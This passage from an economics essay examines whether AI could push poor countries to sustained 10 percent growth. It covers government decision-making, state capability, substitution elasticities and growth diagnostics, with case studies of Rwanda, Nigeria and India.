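Suppose a poor country matched both of these spells for ten years. Farming is 25 percent of its GDP, services are 55 percent and industry is 20 percent. Output per worker rises by 6 percent a year in farming, 4 percent in services and 5 percent in industry, which adds 4.7 points to growth. Workforce growth adds 2.5 points and the continuing move off farms adds 0.9, the figure from an earlier example, so GDP grows by about 8 percent a year. For GDP to grow by 10 percent, output per worker in services would have to rise by about 7.5 percent a year, almost twice as fast as in US retailing's best years.

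AI is better suited to services than most earlier technologies were. It could let a nurse treat conditions that used to need a doctor, help a small shop order the right stock, or let a bank lend to people with no credit history. *Growing Like India* (Fan, Peters and Zilibotti, 2023) found that rising productivity in services such as shops and restaurants was an important cause of higher living standards in India between 1987 and 2011, so services can drive growth without a factory boom. But most of the benefit went to richer people in cities. Many service workers in poor countries also spend much of the day waiting for customers, and AI can't make a barber more productive when there is no one to serve.

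Farming has a similar limit. Families spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, so harvests growing by 6 percent a year would push down crop prices unless the country exported the surplus.

Growth led by services sold within the country has an advantage, because lessons, haircuts and medical advice need few imported goods. Solar panels can also replace imported diesel, although a country has to import the panels first. If such changes lowered the income elasticity of imports from 1.5 to 0.7, exports would have to grow by only 7 percent a year to support 10 percent growth. Payments to foreign AI companies also count as imports, so the elasticity would fall less if tutors and clinics paid for foreign models.

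## Whether better advice would change what governments do

Governments decide many of the things that hold back exports and investment, such as exchange rates, port fees and electricity prices. Half of the 20 percent growth in Amodei's scenario comes from AI improving such decisions. His examples of good decisions in East Asia are promoting exports and resisting the temptation to live off natural resources.

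For AI advice to add 10 percentage points a year, five things have to be true. Good decisions must have caused the East Asian booms. Those decisions must have been hard to find, or better advice would add little. AI must be able to find decisions that would do the same for Malawi or Pakistan today. Governments must want to follow the advice, and officials must be able to carry it out. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 percent. Advice that governments follow only in part could still raise growth, though by less than 10 points.

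### What caused the East Asian booms

Economists still disagree about which decisions mattered. The World Bank's *The East Asian Miracle* (1993) gave most of the credit to low inflation, good schools and openness to trade, and judged that promoting particular industries had generally failed. Alice Amsden had argued in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that such promotion worked in South Korea, where the government gave chosen firms cheap loans and made them meet export targets in return. Dani Rodrik's *Getting Interventions Right* (1995) gave more credit to investment than to exports, and noted that South Korea and Taiwan already had unusually good schooling and equal incomes for such poor economies.

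More recent evidence somewhat supports Amsden's view. Nathan Lane found in *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025) that the heavy industries South Korea promoted from 1973 to 1979 grew faster than others, and that their lead lasted after the support ended. This doesn't show whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

An AI more intelligent than human economists would face the same shortage of evidence. Only 13 economies are on the Commission on Growth and Development's list, and each changed many policies at once. AI could find more evidence in records of individual firms and districts, and governments could try policies in a few regions first, as China did. But such trials take years, even if AI speeds up the analysis.

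There is better evidence for the broader claim that leaders affect growth. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2005) examines 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, so the timing of their deaths was unrelated to the economy. Growth often changed after an autocrat's death but not after a democratic leader's. The paper estimates that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. At that rate, adding 10 points would require a leader almost seven standard deviations better. No human leader has come close to that, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds at such an extreme.

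### The record of expert advice

Poor countries have already received a lot of expert advice. In the 1980s and 1990s, the IMF and the World Bank lent to governments on condition that they cut deficits, opened up to trade and sold state companies. In *What Did Structural Adjustment Adjust?* (2005), William Easterly looked at the 20 countries that received the most of these loans and found that none achieved both reasonable growth and sound policies. Countries in trouble borrow more, so this doesn't prove the advice was bad, but repeated programmes did not fix the countries' problems.

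Governments often didn't do what they had promised. David Dollar and Jakob Svensson found in 2000 that domestic politics, such as whether voters had elected the government, predicted which World Bank programmes succeeded, while the amount of work Bank staff put into them did not. If that still holds, AI that does an adviser's work a hundred times faster won't help much.

Countries that did reform seem to have grown faster. In *The Washington Consensus Works* (2021), Kevin Grier and Robin Grier estimated that large, lasting reforms left countries about 16 percent richer per person after ten years than they would otherwise have been, or about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. AI might design better reforms than the standard package, but for double-digit growth they would have to add more than six times as much.

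### When new knowledge changes policy

Taiwan offers a good precedent for an AI adviser. In the early 1950s, it had an overvalued currency and complicated import controls. The economist S. C. Tsiang argued for devaluation and fewer controls, and won over K. Y. Yin, one of the island's leading economic officials. According to Douglas Irwin's *How Economic Ideas Led to Taiwan's Shift to Export Promotion in the 1950s* (2021), the government adopted much of this from 1958, and exports then grew rapidly. The idea itself seems to have mattered, although American aid officials were also pressing for reform. It still took several years to become policy.

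Stronger evidence comes from *How Research Affects Policy*, in which Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with local governments in Brazil. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then bid for the results of a real study, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They bid the equivalent of about $36 on average, and more for larger studies. Most who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, though about a quarter kept their original estimates.

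The second experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute talk on evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of those invited came. When the researchers checked 15 to 24 months later, 32 percent of municipalities in the control group had sent such letters. Attending the talk raised a municipality's chance of sending them by 10 percentage points, so being invited raised it by about 4 points on average.

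This is impressive for a single talk, and Hjort and colleagues conclude that a lack of information holds back policy. But a reminder letter costs little and threatens no powerful group. The information also came from an association the mayors trusted, and they might respond differently to a foreign company's AI.

Even officials who have seen strong evidence often ignore it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied 30 US cities that had tested changes to their letters and other messages to residents. The cities later used the tested version in only 27 percent of cases. The strength of the results hardly affected whether cities adopted a change, but they were much more likely to adopt one that altered a letter they already sent.

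AI makes expert advice cheap, and any finance minister with a phone can already get a competent explanation of why an overvalued currency hurts exporters. If ignorance of such basic points were the main obstacle to good policy, many governments should soon improve theirs at about the same time.

### When leaders don't want growth

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think ignorance is rarely the main obstacle. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), they write that the leaders of poor countries "get it wrong not by mistake or ignorance but on purpose". Growth creates new industries and newly rich people, who may challenge whoever is in power. A ruler who would lose more from this than he would gain in taxes has good reason to block growth.

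*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) gives the examples of Austria and Russia in the early nineteenth century. Both monarchies resisted railways and factories because they feared that industry would bring revolution, and both fell behind Britain and Germany. In the theory, rulers are most likely to block growth when they are neither completely secure nor facing strong competition. Completely secure rulers don't need to block it, and those who face strong competition risk losing power if they do.

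Soon after Ghana became independent in 1957, its leader, Kwame Nkrumah, brought in Arthur Lewis as an adviser. Lewis later won the Nobel prize for his work on development. He objected to spending on prestige projects, and Nkrumah replied that the advice might be sound economics but that, as a politician, he could not always follow it. Lewis left after little more than a year.

The best-known statistical evidence for this view is more disputed than the examples. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Robinson argued that Europeans set up worse institutions in colonies where settlers died in large numbers, and that these places are poorer today as a result. David Albouy objected in 2012 that they had used other countries' death rates for 36 of the 64 countries, and that the result weakens once the data are corrected. The three economists defended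 their figures.

Edward Glaeser and colleagues made a different criticism in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004). They argued that settlers also brought education, which could explain the pattern just as well, and that poor countries often escape poverty under dictators who choose good policies, as South Korea did, and improve their institutions later. This account is more favorable to Amodei's view, because an AI adviser would have to persuade one ruler instead of changing a whole political system, though the ruler would still have to want growth.

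Clever policy can sometimes get around opposition. In the 1980s, China let many state firms sell extra output at market prices after delivering their quotas at the planned price. People who had profited from the old system kept most of what they had, while markets grew up alongside it. Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland described this in *Reform without Losers* (2000). An AI that could work out who would lose from a reform, and how to compensate them cheaply, might be more useful than one that could only identify the best policy on paper. This is probably the strongest argument for AI advisers. The argument is weaker when rulers fear losing power, because no payment can safely replace it.

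### How slowly governments improve

Even if a government wants growth and has a good plan, its officials still have to collect taxes, run ports and enforce contracts. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) scored 102 developing countries from 0 to 10 on how well their governments could do such things. Only eight had strong capability, and most were small, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Another 49 had weak or very weak capability, and 36 of these had been getting worse in recent decades. Of the 13 that were improving, only three would become strong by 2100 at their current pace.

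The same economists had earlier calculated that Haiti, Afghanistan or Liberia would need hundreds or even thousands of years to reach Singapore's level at their current pace, and decades to reach India's. These figures extend short trends in experts' ratings very far into the future, so they shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but they show how unusual fast improvement would be. A government that scores 3 and gains 0.05 points a year needs 70 years to reach 6.5, the threshold for strong capability, and would have to improve seven times as fast to get there in ten.

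A country doesn't need a strong state to start growing, though. China began its boom with a weak bureaucracy, and since the 1990s several other Asian economies have grown quickly while their governments' capability stagnated or declined. Weak capability is therefore more likely to cut a boom short than to prevent one, which is still a serious problem when growth has to last ten years.

Andrews and colleagues describe reforms that change little, such as plans nobody carries out and computer systems nobody uses. They argue that governments often copy the look of a well-run state, including its laws and organisation charts, because donors reward them for it. AI could make this worse by making laws and plans almost free to write. By mid-2026, only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had a national AI strategy. The other 24 could use AI to draft one in an afternoon, but they would still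 lack the staff and budget to carry it out.

Technology can also fail because officials don't want it to work. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster describe such a case in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008). Nurses in the Indian district of Udaipur had to stamp the time on a card to prove they had come to work, and absent nurses lost pay. Attendance rose at first. Then the health administration began excusing more and more absences, and within a year and a half the scheme had no effect.

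A larger scheme in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, covering about 19 million people, succeeded. It gave people biometric cards for collecting public wages and pensions. *Building State Capacity* (2016), by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, found that the cards cut theft and other losses from the wage programme by about 41 percent. So technology can make one part of a state work much better within a few years when senior politicians back it.

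### AI in tax offices, courts and procurement

The World Development Report has many examples of governments already using AI, though few are experiments with a proper comparison group.

| Task | Country | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding undeclared swimming pools and buildings in aerial photographs | France | About €10 million in extra tax at first, and €40 million after the scheme expanded |
| Assigning mediators to court cases | Kenya | Usually takes one day instead of up to ten |
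| Checking whether an appeal raises issues of general importance | Brazil | 5 seconds instead of 40 minutes |
| Supplying clinics with medicines | Sierra Leone | Access to essential medicines rose by 19% |
| Choosing who gets emergency cash, using phone records and satellite images | Togo | Missed 4–21% fewer poor people than choosing by area |
| Choosing who gets cash, using phone records | Bangladesh | Found 32% of poor households, compared with 52% for a survey of their possessions |

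Most of these results are real improvements to single tasks. Faster sorting of appeals doesn't mean faster judgments if there are too few judges. Machine learning models trained on audits of Brazilian local governments can predict which are likely to be corrupt, but when the report appeared nobody had used the predictions to decide whom to investigate. In Ukraine, a civil society group uses machine learning to flag suspicious government contracts and passes complaints to the authorities. The World Bank credits it with helping save billions of dollars since 2017. Public contract data, an active civil society and regulators willing to act made that possible.

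Mistakes can be serious even in a well-run state, and a weaker one might take longer to notice them. Between 2015 and 2019, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In a World Bank survey for the report, governments cited poor or missing data more often than any other barrier to using AI internally. More than three-quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income governments that responded also called AI's weakness in local languages an important barrier. None of the low-income respondents had official licences for generative AI.

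AI itself can reduce some of these barriers. One study found that using it to digitise large tables cost a fiftieth as much as paying a contractor and produced far fewer errors in the tables' structure. Training can also change officials' attitudes. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, deputy ministers trained in AI became more likely to fund digital projects, and even their untrained subordinates became more supportive.

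Such improvements would probably raise growth most directly through better tax collection. Suppose a government collects taxes worth 13 percent of GDP, and AI helps it collect a fifth more, or another 2.6 percent of GDP. If the government invested all of the extra revenue, and each extra unit of annual output needed 2.5 units of capital, growth could rise by about 1 percentage point a year. This assumes that the government invests well and that the higher taxes don't reduce private investment. Collecting a fifth more would be a great success for a tax office, but the added growth would be only a tenth of what Amodei expects from better decisions.

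### Stronger rulers

AI can also help a government control its people. At least 75 countries were already using AI for surveillance in 2019, according to the World Development Report. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import tools such as facial recognition, especially after unrest. These tools then make further unrest less likely. Amodei expects AI to reduce poverty but sees "no strong reason" to think it will favour democracy or peace.

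In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, completely secure rulers don't need to block growth. If that's right, surveillance might make some rulers more willing to allow growth by making them more secure. China has combined tight control with fast growth for decades. But a secure ruler has no particular reason to pursue growth either, and better surveillance could keep a bad ruler in office for longer.

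Automation could weaken another check on rulers. Governments that depend on taxes from many workers and firms have some reason to keep them productive. A ruler who could get enough revenue from a few foreign-owned data centres and automated mines would need those workers and firms less, as rulers do in some oil states.

Democracy seems to raise growth, but far too little to produce a boom. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20 percent over 25 years, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

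### War

About two-thirds of low-income countries are in conflict or have governments too fragile to provide basic security and services. In 2025, the World Bank calculated that GDP per person in conflict-affected and fragile economies had shrunk by an average of 1.8 percent a year since 2020, while it had grown by 2.9 percent a year in other developing economies.

War can wipe out years of fast growth. If income per person grows by 10 percent a year for seven years, then falls by a fifth during five years of war, its average growth over the 12 years is only 3.8 percent a year. A sudden change of government can do similar damage. Myanmar's economy shrank by about 18 percent in the year of the 2021 military coup, according to the World Bank.

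AI might help by predicting where violence is likely or getting food to people sooner. But wars often start for reasons that better information wouldn't remove. Sudan's war began in 2023 as a struggle for power between the army and a rival force, and each side could use AI to fight the other. According to the World Development Report, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media have also helped spread hatred in Myanmar and Ethiopia.

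Peace has started some of Africa's longest booms. Rwanda and Mozambique both grew by roughly 7 to 8 percent a year for well over a decade after their wars. For a country at war, AI that made a lasting settlement more likely would probably do more for growth than any AI finance minister.

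## Which shortage would hold growth back first

War can stop growth on its own, and so can a lack of electricity, customers or foreign currency. A clinic with free AI diagnosis but no medicines will cure few patients. How much AI can raise growth depends partly on how well the things it makes plentiful can replace the things that stay scarce.

### Why plenty of one input may not help

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). With a σ of zero, a country needs its inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. With a very high σ, either input will do. For two equally important inputs, A and B, the standard formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

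output = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Suppose A is expertise, B is everything physical, such as roads and power, and both start at 1. With a σ of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/B). If AI makes expertise 100 times as plentiful, output rises from 1 to 2 ÷ (0.01 + 1), or 1.98. Even unlimited expertise would only double output. If that doubling took ten years, output would grow by about 7 percent a year and then stop growing.

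By then, another tenfold increase in expertise would raise output by less than 1 percent, while doubling B would almost double output. B has become the binding constraint, meaning that easing this shortage would raise growth most. The table shows how much the result depends on σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a hundredfold rise in A | Growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 3.0% |
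| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.6 times | 10.2% |
| 1 | 10 times | 25.9% |
| 2 | 30 times | 40.6% |

Forecasters disagree about AI and growth partly because they assume different elasticities of substitution, which measure how easily one input can replace another. Epoch AI's GATE model uses about 0.6. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 because most studies find that capital and labour are poor substitutes. They also note that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent after 2000, even as computing power soared. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that an office computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is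 nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

The low elasticity keeps growth slow in their simulations. If automation continues at its historical pace, US growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. Jones argues in a related paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that growth will speed up only once machines do the vast majority of the tasks that hold output back. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects that to happen much sooner, with growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones considers.

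These elasticities come from US data and could be higher or lower in a poor country. A poor country can import some of what it lacks, such as machines, fuel and now expertise, but it can't import a court system or a road to the port. People also find more substitutes when they have longer to adjust. Mobile phones, for example, let many African countries skip most of the landline network.

### O-rings and weak links

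Michael Kremer made a similar argument in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product is worth something only if every step in making it goes right. If a factory has ten steps and workers get each one right 80 percent of the time, only 11 percent of its products are sound. If AI perfects five of the steps, that share rises to 33 percent, and if it perfects all ten, to 100 percent. Perfecting the first five triples output, but most of the possible gain comes from perfecting the other five.

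Jones applied this kind of reasoning to whole economies in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011). Firms buy from one another, so a power shortage disrupts a bakery's ovens and also raises the price of the flour it buys from the mill. If purchases from other firms make up half the value of what each firm sells, a 10 percent fall in every firm's productivity lowers total output by 19 percent. Gains spread in the same way, so AI that made every firm 10 percent more productive would raise total output by 21 percent.

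### How economists look for the binding constraint

The best-known method for finding a country's binding constraint comes from Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*. They start from a simple growth model, which in words is:

growth = responsiveness × (return on investment × share the investor keeps − cost of finance)

Suppose responsiveness is 0.5, investments return 15 percent, investors keep 80 percent of that, and finance costs 10 percent. The economy grows by 0.5 × (12 − 10), or 1 percent. If AI raises the return to 20 percent, growth rises to 3 percent. But where taxes, theft and bribes leave investors only 40 percent of the return, they earn 6 percent before AI and 8 percent after it. Both are below the 10 percent cost of finance, so they have no reason to invest.

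The method turns this formula into a decision tree. An economist first asks whether investment is low because returns are low or because finance is expensive. Low returns may come from a lack of skills, roads or power, poor technology, or the risk that someone else will take the profits. Expensive finance may come from low saving, poorly run banks or foreign lenders who have lost confidence.

Brazil and El Salvador show why the first branch matters. Around 2000, both had low investment, low saving and little schooling. Brazil paid very high interest rates, had borrowed heavily abroad, and grew whenever foreign lenders became more willing to lend, so finance was probably its main problem. El Salvador had some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America, and its banks lent to firms in neighbouring countries because they couldn't find enough borrowers at home. More saving would have helped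 Brazil but done little for El Salvador. Extra schooling also looked more useful in Brazil, where educated workers earned an unusually large premium.

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, set out what to look for further down the tree. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, summarises their four signs of a binding constraint:

1. Its shadow price, meaning what people would pay for a little more of the scarce thing, is high.
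2. Growth or investment changes noticeably when the constraint eases or tightens.
3. People spend money or effort to get round it.
4. The firms that do well are mostly those that need little of it.

The fourth sign works like studying a desert's animals. Plenty of camels and no hippos suggest that water is short.

### What critics say about the method

These symptoms can be misleading, so Avinash Dixit wanted researchers to work out how often each shortage produces each one. Suppose power is the binding constraint in 30 percent of slow-growing countries, and that 90 percent of those countries have many private generators, as do half of the remaining slow-growing countries. Finding many generators then raises the probability that power is binding only from 30 to 44 percent. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for most shortages.

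Finance is particularly hard to rule out. *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, calls this one of the thorniest lessons of more than a decade of practice. Firms nearly always say they want cheaper loans, even when their real problem is a lack of customers.

Other critics question the search for a single constraint. According to Lippolis, Francisco Rodriguez asks why a government should remove one obstacle completely instead of halving two. If four inputs are equally scarce and σ is 0.5, doubling one of them raises output by only 14 percent. Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf point out that the method can't handle cases where both the supply of something and the demand for it are missing. For example, a town may have no engineers because no firm there would hire them, and no firms that need engineers because there are none to hire.

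Jesus Felipe and Norio Usui object that the method treats more investment as the route to growth, when a country can also grow by using its existing capital better. The method is also used to find what holds growth back now, while sustained double-digit growth depends on what will hold it back over the next ten years. The Dominican Republic, for example, grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002 exposed its weak institutions.

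### Rwanda

Rwanda, a landlocked low-income country of 14.6 million people, is already close to double-digit growth. The World Bank estimates that its GDP grew by an average of 8.5 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and by 9.4 percent in 2025, or about 7 percent per person. It expects GDP growth of a little over 7 percent a year through 2028.

Rwanda's most pressing shortage seems to be foreign currency. Its current account deficit, roughly how much more it spends abroad than it earns there, was more than 10 percent of GDP in 2025. Foreign direct investment covered about a third of that, and most of the rest came from borrowing. The World Bank expects public debt to rise from about 72 percent of GDP to a peak of 78 percent in 2027, while foreign grants are shrinking.

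This shortage has slowed growth before. IGC (2018), a research centre that advises governments, calls low domestic saving a binding constraint and notes that growth fell to 4.7 percent when donors cut aid in 2012, compared with an average of 8 percent over the period. Interest rates don't show the shortage clearly, because the central bank's rate was below inflation in February 2026 (7.25 percent against 9.2 percent) and much of the government's foreign borrowing is at subsidised rates.

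Rwanda would need less foreign saving if it exported more, and transport is a large part of why it doesn't. *Unlocking Rwanda's Export Potential* (Fuje, Jankulov Suljagić and colleagues, 2026) describes a country "growing faster than it can build up its exports". The exports that do well suit a landlocked country. Tourism and conferences earn foreign currency without any goods being shipped. Gold, which is worth a great deal per kilogram, rose from less than 1 percent of goods exports in 2010 to nearly a third in 2022. But Rwanda imports much of the gold it sells, so its net foreign currency earnings from gold are far smaller than the export totals.

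AI can ease this shortage only indirectly. It can handle customs paperwork, plan lorry routes and help Rwandans sell services online, but Kigali will still be more than 1,000 kilometres from the sea. If foreign currency became plentiful, a lack of skills would probably hold growth back next, and AI could help much more with skills than with transport. Fuje and colleagues find that Rwanda does worse than its neighbours on human capital. Sida (2024), the Swedish aid agency, also lists a skills gap among the main obstacles for private firms, along with the small home market and the cost of electricity and loans.

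### Nigeria

Nigeria's economy grew by about 4 percent in 2025, or less than 2 percent per person. Electricity shows most of the signs of a binding constraint. The grid typically delivers about 5 gigawatts to more than 230 million people. In 2019 the Access to Energy Institute, a non-profit, estimated that Nigerians owned 22 million small petrol generators, with a combined capacity about eight times what the grid delivered. Power from these generators usually costs far more than power from the grid, so the shadow price of electricity is high. Banks, phone companies and film-makers, which need little power or can afford their own, have done well, while most textile mills have closed.

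Volker Treichel's *Putting Nigeria to Work* (2010), a World Bank study, also treated poor power supply as a main obstacle. The evidence is weakest on whether better power supply raises growth. Nigeria grew by about 7 percent a year in the 2000s, helped by high oil prices, though its grid hardly improved.

A shortage of foreign currency may have been the tighter constraint until recently. In early June 2023, a dollar cost around 60 percent more on the street than at the official rate. The government then let the currency fall, and by 2025 the gap had almost disappeared. Growth rose by only about 1 percentage point between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that other shortages constrained growth almost as much.

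AI could help run the grid better, but much of the problem is financial. Customers don't pay all their bills, politicians have kept prices below cost, and by 2025 the government owed power producers about 4 trillion naira, or more than $2.5 billion. Solar panels would help sooner than better software. If the power supply improved, the cost of borrowing would probably be the next limit on growth. The central bank's interest rate was 27 percent at the end of 2025, while inflation was about 15 percent, and few factories earn enough to repay loans at such rates.

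### India

India is the hardest of these countries to diagnose because its economy is already growing quickly, by about 7.5 percent in the year to March 2026. Finance doesn't look like the main limit. At the end of 2025 the central bank's rate was 5.25 percent, and bad loans had fallen to about 2 percent of bank lending. Many companies that could borrow chose not to expand.

High taxes don't seem to be holding back private investment. In 2019 India cut its basic corporate tax rate from 30 to 22 percent, and private investment hardly rose as a share of GDP, although the pandemic makes this a poor test.

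A more likely constraint is the difficulty of running large workplaces staffed by people with little schooling. Land is hard to buy, permits take time, and labour law has long required factories with 100 or more workers to get government permission for layoffs. Many firms avoid the labour rules by hiring through contractors, who supplied about 42 percent of workers in registered factories in 2023–24, roughly twice the share in 2000. The industries that thrive, such as software and medicines, employ few unskilled workers.

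In November 2025, India's new labour codes raised the size at which firms need government permission to lay off workers to 300 employees. If factories now grow and hire much faster, that will be good evidence that the old rules held them back. If they don't, weak demand may better explain their slow growth, since Indian factories have been running at only about three-quarters of capacity.

AI could make it cheaper to comply with the rules, but it can't change them or settle who owns a piece of land. It may even strengthen the existing pattern by raising returns in industries that already employ few unskilled workers.

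If large employers did expand, saving would probably be the next limit. Growth of 10 percent would require investing about 43 percent of GDP, according to the formula in the section on capital. India now invests 33 percent. The World Bank's *Becoming a High-Income Economy in a Generation* (2025) recommends raising investment to 40 percent by 2035 for a target of 7.8 percent growth.

### The three countries compared

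The table is a judgement based on this evidence. The case is strongest for Rwanda, where published studies largely agree, and weakest for India.

| | Rwanda | Nigeria | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in latest year | 9.4% | about 4% | about 7.5% |
| What seems to bind now | Foreign currency, partly because of transport costs | Electricity | The cost of running large workplaces |
| High shadow price | Partly hidden by subsidised loans | Yes | Unclear |
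| Growth responds | Yes, when aid fell in 2012 | Unclear | Too early to tell |
| People pay to get round it | Yes, with air freight and foreign loans | Yes, with generators | Yes, with contract workers |
| Survivors need little of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does AI ease it? | Indirectly | Indirectly | Hardly |
| What would probably bind next | Skills | Cost of finance | Saving |

Advice and software, which AI supplies most cheaply, are not the main shortage in any of the three. AI could still raise growth in all of them, because the main shortage is rarely the only one limiting growth.

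### How quickly each shortage can ease

A shortage does less damage if a country can fix it within a year or two. The table lists some of the fastest fixes on record, most of them from earlier sections. The last column is a judgement about whether AI could shorten the time.

| Shortage | A fast case | Time taken | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on phones | ChatGPT's spread to middle-income countries | Months | It already has |
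| Bad currency rules | Nigeria's 2023 reform | Days, after years of delay | Hardly, because the delay is political |
| Customs delays | Rwanda, from 11 days to 1.5 | 2 years | Yes |
| Power for firms | Pakistan's solar boom | 1–3 years | A little |
| Large power stations | Tanzania's Julius Nyerere dam | 6 years | Somewhat, through better design |
| Power for households | Rwanda, from about 10% of people to 61% | 12 years | A little |
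| Export industries | South Korea, from $33 million to $10 billion | 17 years | Perhaps, though it could also cost them customers |
| A working bureaucracy | The 20 fastest reformers of the twentieth century | 20 years on average | In some offices |
| An educated workforce | Singapore, from mostly unschooled to mostly secondary-educated | 24 years | Yes, by doing skilled work itself |
| Widespread corruption | The 20 fastest reformers of the twentieth century | 27 years on average | Only where leaders want it to |

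The Rwandan customs figures are from Fuje and colleagues, and the 61 percent for electricity in 2022 is from SEforALL's *Energizing Rwanda's Development*. The times for bureaucracy and corruption are from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2011*. They show how long the fastest countries took to reach an adequate standard, and most countries take far longer.

AI could save poorer economies the most time by easing a shortage of skills. Santos and Hani report in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, often without pupils learning much. So far, AI has helped skilled people more reliably than it has replaced them, but that could change faster than any school system can.

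In transport, too, a quick improvement can leave the larger problem unsolved. After East African countries combined their customs procedures, the trip from the port of Dar es Salaam to Rwanda took 7 days instead of 21, and transport costs fell by two-thirds. Yet Rwanda's trade deficit remained large. Better procedures could remove the waiting, but the remaining transport cost depends on roads, fuel and distance.

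Inputs that are slow to improve don't always stop a boom. China boomed despite a weak bureaucracy, and Ethiopia despite wasteful public investment. But a slow input tends to matter more the longer the others grow faster. In the earlier CES example with a σ of 0.5, if the inputs AI can improve grow by 20 percent a year and the others by 3 percent, output grows by 10.9 percent in the first year but only 6.0 percent in the tenth, and averages 8.2 percent over the decade. For that average to reach 10 percent, the slow inputs would have to grow by about 5 percent a year.

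If AI could supply half of the inputs to production and made them unlimited within ten years, while the other inputs grew by 3 percent a year, growth would average just over 10 percent over the decade and then fall back to 3 percent. But half is a high estimate for countries where most people farm, trade or build. If AI could supply only a quarter, growth would average about 6 percent over the decade.
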